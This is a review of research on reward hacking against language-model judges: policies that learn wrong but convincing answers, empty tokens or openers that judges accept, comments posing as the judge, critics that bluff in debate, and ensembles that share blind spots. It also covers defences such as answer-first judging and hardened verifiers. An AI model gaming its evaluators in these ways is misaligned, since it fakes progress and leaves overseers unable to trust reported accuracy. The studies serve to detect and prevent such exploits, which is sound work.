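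In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The same model then acted as a pointwise judge, accepting or rejecting each answer without a reference answer, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the accepted ones. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou rewarded actual correctness and kept everything else the same, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so DPO itself did not cause the inflation.

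How far a judge can overstate accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. Let a be the policy's true accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

The last step holds because f is at most 1 and m is at least 0. At an accuracy of 0.20, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 0.80, and the observed overstatement of 0.74 is close to that limit. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 0.84, so the overstatement could be at most 0.16. The observed overstatement was 0.09.

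The bound is arithmetic, so it gives the maximum possible inflation but doesn't predict how much will occur. A small gap doesn't mean the judge is sound. In the run with reasoning, the gap was small because there were few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of them. The maximum also rises if training makes the policy worse, as it did in Wang's run with the weakest judge.

Whether a policy finds these errors depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

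### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93 percent of these problems on its own, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it accepted wrong answers. A judge predicts its verdict from everything in its prompt, including the proposed solution. If the steps are tidy and lead to a definite number, following them is easier than working out the problem separately, and an arithmetic slip in the middle leaves the rest looking normal. The verdict then reflects how much the text resembles a correct solution. When instructed to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers.

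Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing answers, and counted a solution as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the proposed solution throughout. On the same 128 test questions, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the solution gave nearly the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

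This procedure effectively turns a pointwise judge into a verifier that supplies its own reference answer. If the judge's answer is independent of the proposed one, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, about 7 percent here. The false-positive rate under the earlier instruction was 71.9 percent, about ten times that limit, which is good evidence that the judge had not been working independently.

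The order of the steps may not account for the whole improvement. The ordinary judge had to give its score before its explanation, within 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiments, the model that solved the problems itself could reason first and had 2,048 tokens. Some of the benefit may come from having room to calculate, which would fit with Liu and colleagues getting better results from judges with longer reasoning.

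Answer-first judging also worked as a training reward. With the solution hidden, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65 to 89 percent. Answer-first judging prevented false progress, but true accuracy stayed about the same.

Very small judges may not benefit from committing to their own solution before judging. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the ones it rated highest. As the number of samples increased from 1 to 16, the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. Making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter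 judge, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

### Training with an opposing critic

Debate is meant to help a judge that can't solve the problem alone. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and the judge reads both, then decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. One policy plays and trains on both roles, but only the solver's first answer is used after training. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which may well have more than 14 billion parameters.

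Without a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

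With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, while training on the reference answers reached 77.3. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training on reference answers, or about 45 percent. That figure is approximate because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on reference answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, since developers without reference answers can't tell when to stop training. Slower training could explain part of this stability, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver.

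The critic exploited the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. The researchers therefore limited the visible critique to 50 to 150 words, though the critic could reason privately at any length. The critic still used bold text, capitals and demands for a particular verdict. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solver.

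The authors accept some of this, arguing that a defence lawyer may make a weak case as long as the court reaches the right result. However, the 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Honest persuasion was also hard to learn. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

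Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This result is encouraging for small judges, although the rebuttals contained words in capitals and accusations of their own.

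### Questions of taste

The accuracy figures for answer-first judging and debate come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Answer-first judging also depends on such tasks to work, because the judge accepts an answer when it matches the one the judge wrote. Two good essays on the same subject don't match, so a judge that had written its own essay would have no clear rule for accepting another. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try it. Fixed rubrics did not protect the 14-billion-parameter judge in Liu and colleagues' runs, so a rubric alone is unlikely to be enough.

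Debate could in principle be used for essays or advice, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or sycophantic ones when there is no objective answer. Their warning is worth taking seriously because the critic's emphasis and bluffing worked even in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks with a more powerful held-out model in place of the truth, but a policy can also learn to fool a gold judge like this.

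The sycophancy tests cover opinions, but they can compare a judge only with human preferences or annotators' judgments. People chose flattery about half the time in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so a judge that matched them perfectly would also reward it about half the time. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Many requests also combine taste with fact. If a user asks for an encouraging reply to a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, people can disagree about the right tone, but the medical risk is a matter of fact. A judge could record its own assessment of the risk before reading the reply, though none of these studies tested judging the factual part separately.

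## Adversarial phrasing and which flaw gets exploited first

The wrong answers that the judges accepted in Zhou's experiments looked like solutions. Some judges also accept text that contains no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a phrase used to introduce reasoning. Even verifiers that are given the reference answer do this.

### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. On another 5,000 questions, 94 percent of the trained policy's answers were the same two-word opener and nothing else, and nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The verifier marked about 90 percent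 of these empty answers correct.

The researchers then tested ten such texts on five sets of questions, from school maths to general reasoning. Four were symbols or a blank space, and six were opening phrases in four languages. None contains an answer, so every time a judge accepts one, it is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one text on one question set (%) |
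|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Verifier with ordinary fine-tuning, 7B | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Verifier also trained on empty answers, 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A judge's highest false-acceptance rate is probably a better guide to risk than its average, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single text that works. General-Verifier has a low average rate but accepted one opener on 87 percent of competition maths problems.

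Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model is still no use as a verifier, because its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their solution, ignoring the policy's answer.

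The results of removing the question from the prompt fit this explanation. The 72-billion-parameter model's average rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school maths and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder maths. It fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of general reasoning questions, where checking whether two answers mean the same thing often requires the question.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 types of adversarial text and found instead that larger Qwen2.5 models were generally fooled less often. The average rate was 6.2 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7 at 7 billion, 2.2 at 14 billion, 2.6 at 32 billion and 1.2 at 72 billion. They left the question out of the prompt for these models, which may be why the largest ones did so much better than in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics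 were far easier to fool, with averages of 23.7 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and 12.0 percent at 72 billion.

Asking a general-purpose judge to reason first does not reliably protect it. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, its average rate rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The same change lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent. These models had not been trained to reason about verdicts, unlike the distilled judges of Liu and colleagues.

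Some newer models still have the problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7 percent of them, although the prompt omitted the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted a reasoning opener on 1.5 percent, a one-word verdict on 0.4 percent, and none of the other texts. Neither size nor release date reliably shows whether a model is vulnerable, so developers have to test the specific model they use.

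Testing a judge on a fixed list of texts can also make it look safer than it is. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that searches a judge's own output distribution for short texts that change its verdict. These texts produced false-positive rates above 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because a policy might never write some of the texts. More realistic additions to an answer succeeded 27.5 to 58 percent of the time against Llama-based judges and at most 23 percent of the time against judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

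### Training judges on known exploits

Zhao and colleagues made a more resistant verifier by adding empty answers to its training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary verdicts. The average false-positive rate on the ten test texts fell to 0.1 percent, even though none of those texts were among the fragments. On ordinary answers, the verifier agreed with GPT-4o as closely as one trained without the fragments.

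Most of the improvement, however, came without the fragments. The verifier trained only on the 160,000 ordinary verdicts had an average rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the original Qwen2.5-7B, though the two models received different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The fragments mainly removed the remaining weaknesses, such as an opener that this verifier still accepted on about 11 percent of general reasoning questions.

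Fine-tuning can also make a verifier easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to verify maths answers. After training, it recognized 62 percent of the correct answers that a rule-based check had rejected, up from 49 percent, and the answers it accepted were more likely to be correct. But adversarial text also fooled it more often, with the average success rate across 13 types rising from 12.3 to 18.8 percent.

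They used this verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, consulting it only when the rule-based check rejected an answer. After about 450 steps, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers, and accuracy later collapsed. The policy was writing single symbols or long strings of random characters. On general science questions, the divergence began after about 200 steps. The researchers found no exploitation when they used the original model as the verifier.

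The 3-billion-parameter verifier xVerify, which outputs only its verdict, held up much better. Adversarial texts fooled it 0.4 percent of the time on average. In a training run of about 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment at every step the researchers reported. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial texts have less to act on when a verifier writes no reasoning. But the general-purpose judges in Zhao's main test also had to answer only yes or no, and several failed badly. A verifier's training probably matters at least as much as whether it writes out its reasoning.

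*Checking the Checkers* reports a stronger test than that of Zhao and colleagues, who did not train a policy against their improved verifier. Policies trained against an ordinary judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on a maths dataset, mostly by writing nothing. Fine-tuning the judge on texts found by the search method cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A fresh search still found texts that the hardened judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time, so one round of this training does not remove every weakness. The training also covers only short texts, while the policies of Liu and colleagues fooled judges with much longer ones.

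### How often a policy stumbles on a flaw

A list of texts that a judge accepts does not tell a developer which of them a policy will learn. The original 1.5-billion model in Huang's experiments accepted a lone symbol about 24 percent of the time, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Lyu and colleagues start from the point that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. They define

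exposure = propensity × false-positive rate,

where propensity is the share of the policy's answers that contain the pattern before training. Multiplying by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start, and Lyu and colleagues usually give exposure in that form.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2 percent of them, it appeals to authority by claiming that some advanced method has confirmed the answer. The judge accepts 61 percent of these, so they earn about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. Another 1 percent simply assert that the answer is correct. The judge accepts 90 percent of those, so they earn about 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 rewards per step. The policy should therefore learn to appeal to authority first, even though bare assertions fool the judge more often.

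### The experiment

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. All seven judges were verifiers that were given the reference answer. Six had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the seventh was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of patterns, including empty symbols, random characters, one-word verdicts, fake system messages and reasoning openers. They measured each judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems with one fixed text per family, because texts within a family can differ greatly.

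Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 families, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities artificially by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct answers, but each family's text made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the set. Across three versions of the policy, every family received each of the three shares once. This separated how often a family appeared from how easily it fooled the judge.

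Of the 36 main runs, 24 tested four judges against all three versions of the policy, on both hard and easy problems. Another 9 used hard problems and three other judges, which had been held back to test whether the results transferred. The last 3 used a policy whose fine-tuning data contained no adversarial texts.

The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test answers that contained the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. They recorded every exposure before training began.

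### Results

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 runs with seeded texts. In all 12, the pattern they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had the highest value on neither measure, so neither one alone would have identified it.

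Lyu and colleagues also ran two smaller sets of tests, recording their predictions in advance. In four runs, they repeated an earlier experiment but used a rule to reject one of the patterns. In six others, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure conflicted with one of its two components.

| Runs | Correct by exposure | Correct by false-positive rate alone | Correct by propensity alone |
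|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation (12) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked (4) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two patterns seeded (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The example with 256 answers is based on two of the runs with two seeded patterns, but its figures of 2 and 1 percent are the patterns' shares of the fine-tuning data. The policies produced bare assertions in only about 0.4 to 0.6 percent of their answers, so the true gap in exposure was wider than in the example. In both runs, the policies exploited appeals to authority first, at steps 60 and 50.

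Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was nearly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if exploitation begins once a pattern has earned a certain number of rewards. The fitted relation predicts a start at about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and about step 120 for an exposure of 2.3. When only two patterns were seeded, exploitation began earlier, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, but still within the range the researchers had recorded.

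Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen pattern that a policy exploited had higher exposure than a randomly chosen one that it did not exploit in 97.4 percent of cases. The exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate in 93.7 percent. A developer who can test only the judge would therefore still learn a good deal about which patterns a policy will exploit, but much less about which one it will exploit first.

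Predicting that the judges with the lowest static accuracy would be exploited did worse than guessing. Lyu and colleagues tested Huang's fine-tuned verifier and the model it was made from, which scored 97.9 and 93.3 percent on ordinary answers from the policy. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. The verifier accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, with the same propensities, so the difference came from the judges' false-positive rates.

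### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of 21 seeded runs on those problems and in none of 12 on easy ones, which the policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. Some patterns did not spread on the easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

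The explanation lies in GRPO's advantage formula. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the formula gives

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

At q = 0.2 this is about 1.87, and at q = 0.7 it is about 0.61. An accepted exploit stands out more on a hard problem, where most other attempts in the group fail, than on an easy one, where many succeed. At the judges' actual acceptance rates early in training, the two values differed by a factor of about 2.6.

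Rejections matter as well. A rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.47 at q = 0.2 and −1.43 at q = 0.7. If the judge accepts a pattern 61 percent of the time, the pattern's average advantage is therefore

at q = 0.2: 0.61 × 1.87 − 0.39 × 0.47 = 0.96

at q = 0.7: 0.61 × 0.61 − 0.39 × 1.43 = −0.18.

A pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer, so the same pattern with the same judge gains on hard problems and loses on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that accounts for this. In the runs with the first four judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than plain exposure did (99.3 percent against 97.4 percent).

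The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. In practice, developers can't simply avoid hard problems, because a policy has little left to learn from problems it already solves.

### Blocking one flaw and predicting the next

The four runs with a blocked pattern simulate what a developer might do after discovering a flaw. In two of them, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The outcome didn't change, because the policy exploited a different pattern, as it had without the block. A developer who patches the flaw with the highest false-positive rate may therefore gain no protection.

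In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy exploited another pattern. In one run, this was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern never spread. The judge accepted it 30 percent of the time, but also accepted 26 percent of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern offered almost no advantage.

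Even when exposure correctly predicts the first exploit, it may not predict the one that dominates later. In six of the runs with exploitation, a second pattern took off after the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. As the first pattern spreads, the average acceptance rate in each group rises towards that pattern's own rate. After that, only answers the judge accepts even more often can become more common. In three of these runs, the second pattern had completely replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training had been well below that of any pattern that was exploited first. This can happen only if the policy still occasionally produces the second pattern. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the answers, so it could not take over.

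Exposure also doesn't measure how much damage an exploit does. In the keyword experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the damage depended on which word or phrase the verifier rewarded. When the verifier rewarded a polite opening, the policy added it to mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it rewarded the name of a programming language, training collapsed because the policy wrote imitation code with invented output. Phrases that were common at the start caused collapse if they went with wrong answers and a plateau if they went with correct ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually died out, but those that went with correct answers sometimes spread with them, so a pattern with low initial exposure may not stay rare.

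### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of Lyu's experiment is that fine-tuning introduced the patterns. In the main runs, adversarial texts replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three runs without these texts showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The runs with two seeded patterns are more realistic, but there were only six. The experiment also tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only patterns that researchers already knew about.

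Policies can find such flaws without seeding, as they did in the runs of Zhao and Huang and in *Checking the Checkers*. Two of those policies were larger, and in Huang's maths run the exploitation began only after 300 steps. Nobody had measured exposure before these runs, so they show that the problem is real but not that a developer could have predicted it.

Measuring exposure requires relatively few answers. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5 percent of what one training run generates. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers probably has an exposure of at most 0.19. If the fitted relation held that far outside the data, such a pattern would need about 1,500 steps to take off. That is reassuring for a 300-step run but much less so for runs as long as those of Liu and colleagues.

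### What should carry over to pairwise rankers

No one has tested exposure with a pairwise ranker. The principle should carry over, because a policy still has to produce a pattern before a ranker can reward it. The particular texts that work probably won't carry over, because a lone symbol can pass a verifier that checks each answer by itself, but a ranker would usually compare it with a real attempt at the task, and the symbol should lose.

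A ranker has no false-positive rate, so the closest equivalent is how often an answer with the pattern beats the policy's ordinary answers. Suppose one of eight answers contains extra padding and beats each ordinary answer 70 percent of the time. Its expected win rate is 70 percent, while the other seven average 47 percent, so training reinforces the padding. Once all eight answers contain it, they beat each other half the time, and padding no longer raises an answer's win rate. A pattern that beats padded answers could then take over, much as patterns with higher false-positive rates did in Lyu's runs. If the ranker's preferences form a cycle, exploits might keep replacing one another indefinitely.

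The role of difficulty should change more. Win rates in a group always average one half, so a ranker cannot reject nearly every answer to a hard prompt. Static tests by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that the prompts most open to exploitation may instead be those where the policy's answers are about equal in quality.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some related evidence from judges that grade answers with rubrics. It gave these judges known biases and studied how easily policies discovered and exploited them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies never exploited two of the eight biases and began exploiting the others after 68 to 478 steps, taking longer when a bias was less related to the task. How easily a policy can discover a flaw therefore seems to matter outside verification too, although the researchers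 had added these biases themselves.

For essays or advice, the hardest part of measuring exposure would be deciding what to look for. A program can easily recognize Lyu's 14 families because a maths answer with no mathematics in it is plainly suspect. A developer using a ranker could sample the starting policy, compare answers that differ in length, formatting or agreement with the user, and record how common each feature is and how often the ranker prefers answers that have it. This would cover the exploits that researchers have already described, but would miss ones like the invented usage rules in Liu's experiments, which nobody would have thought to look for.

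## Trials of judge ensembles

An exploit that works on one judge may not work on another. A judge ensemble combines the verdicts of several judges into one reward, which should make it harder for a policy to gain reward from a mistake that only one judge makes. The experiments below combined pointwise judges, some of which only accept or reject an answer, and did not combine pairwise rankers.

### Ways of combining judges

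Suppose m judges give an answer the scores r₁, r₂, …, rₘ. Three common rewards are

mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

lowest score = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ)

penalized mean = mean − λ × variance of the m scores,

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies them, with λ = 0.5, to three invented answers.

| Answer | Judges' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
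| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one judge | 5, 5, 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the judges' scores ranks the answer that fools one judge above the sound answer. The two cautious rules avoid this error, but all three rules rank the answer that fools every judge first.

When each of m judges can only accept (1) or reject (0) an answer, a majority vote accepts it if the verdicts add up to more than m/2. A unanimous vote accepts it only if they add up to m, which is equivalent to using the lowest score.

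Scores from different judges also need a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, so adding a constant to all of a judge's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean score across judges, but they can make the lowest score meaningless, because it may always come from the judge with the lowest constant.

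Another method averages the judges' parameters instead of their scores. If θ₁, …, θₘ are the parameters of m judges with the same architecture, the merged judge has the parameters (θ₁ + … + θₘ)/m. It takes no more compute to run than a single judge.

### How shared errors limit the benefit

Let every judge's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

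[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging five judges with independent errors leaves 20 percent of a single judge's error variance. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, 60 percent remains, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50 percent. Five such judges reduce the variance as much as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones.

The effect on selection is even smaller. In the earlier winner's-curse example, where quality and a single judge's error varied equally, half of a high score reflected real quality. Using five judges whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.5 raises that share to 62.5 percent, and adding more judges could raise it to at most 67 percent.

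Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for best-of-n. Let v be a bound on how widely the mean's error varies, which for normal errors is the variance above. The expected loss in quality, compared with picking the truly best of the n answers, is at most

2√(2v log n).

Averaging provably lowers this limit whenever the judges are equally noisy and their errors are not perfectly correlated. With ρ = 0.5, going from one judge to five lowers it by 23 percent, and no number of judges can lower it by more than 29 percent. The result caps the possible damage but doesn't guarantee a better answer on any given prompt.

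The guarantee assumes that, among the answers the search considers, very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If a policy adapts to earlier scores, the assumption must still hold after everything the policy has tried. Training against a judge can easily violate the assumption because it moves the policy toward answers the judge overrates. Afrin and Shihab exclude such cases.

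Disagreement among the judges is an unreliable warning because it reflects only the part of their error that averaging removes. On average, the variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m, which is 0.4σ² in the example with five judges. The other 0.6σ² of a single judge's error variance remains in the mean. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores look the same as those of accurate judges rating an answer that really is 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a reference answer or a human rating, can distinguish these cases.

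*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy optimized against it approaches the one that the members' average preferences would produce. If that average is biased, adding more members does not remove the bias.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real judges, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This may be too pessimistic, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error the four share.

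A second test checked whether judges could pick correct solutions to school maths problems. A very weak policy, which solved about 3 percent of problems per attempt, wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10.0 percent of the problems, 2.8 points more than single judges averaged. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 36.7 percent of the problems, so the ensemble missed most of the available gain. No other combination rule did measurably better or worse than the mean.

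### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defense against overoptimization. They trained judges with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five judges trained on the same data, which differed only in the order they saw the data and the random starting values of their final scoring layer.

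In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter judges raised the final gold score above the single-judge average by up to about 30 percent without label noise and 75 percent with it. The lowest-score and penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean still did when labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization over 3,000 steps of PPO but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single judge needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Disagreement among the judges helps explain why caution mattered. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the judges' mean score, but only about 20 percent when the reward penalized disagreement. Ensembles of four and five judges performed about equally well.

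These conditions favoured ensembles because the label errors were random. Human labels can also contain consistent preferences that every judge learns. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations as a helpful assistant. For its third task, writing news summaries that agree with the source article, the judges learned from labelled examples of whether one text supports another.

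One study used T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters as judges. At each size, the researchers pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

All 25 judges of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on fixed test data, but they behaved differently under optimization. When a 3-billion-parameter judge picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Other judges with the same pretraining scored the pick 1.96 points higher, and judges with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. Judges that share pretraining therefore tend to overrate the same answers.

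The more diverse ensembles also did better. When a single 3-billion-parameter judge selected Reddit summaries, a larger T5 evaluator preferred them to the starting policy's summaries in 85.3 percent of cases. This rose to 87.3 percent with five judges that differed only in fine-tuning and 90.0 percent with five that also differed in pretraining. Taking the plain mean of the judges' scores usually matched or beat the cautious rules, unlike in Coste's noisy simulations. During reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell in many runs with single judges, but with the most diverse ensembles it fell only when the judges had 220 million parameters. PaLM 2, which was not trained on the judges' training data, detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator did.

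### Exploits that fool every member

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8 percent in the training data.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- They also copied much longer passages from the original posts.
- News summaries became shorter.
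- They also left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative.

Human labellers slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, so the judges may have learned those preferences from the data. Lists are harder to explain this way, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suggest that judges tend to disagree about borderline answers but extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data, where a penalty for disagreement gives no protection.

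Using judges from different developers does not solve the problem either. Zhou gave Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B a policy's convincing wrong answers in school maths, which the earlier held-out check had revealed. Even when all three judges had to agree, they accepted an average of 65 percent of the wrong answers across three training runs. In the most favourable run they accepted 55 percent, up from 44 percent before the policy's training.

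Correlated mistakes account for only part of this. After training, each judge was fooled more than half the time (acceptance rates of 91, 57 and 92 percent), so a unanimous vote would have let through about 47 percent even if their mistakes had been independent. Before training, independent mistakes would have let through 24 percent, compared with the observed 44.

Zhou then used the unanimous vote as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, with no change in true accuracy. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model not used in the reward rose from 56 to 85 percent.

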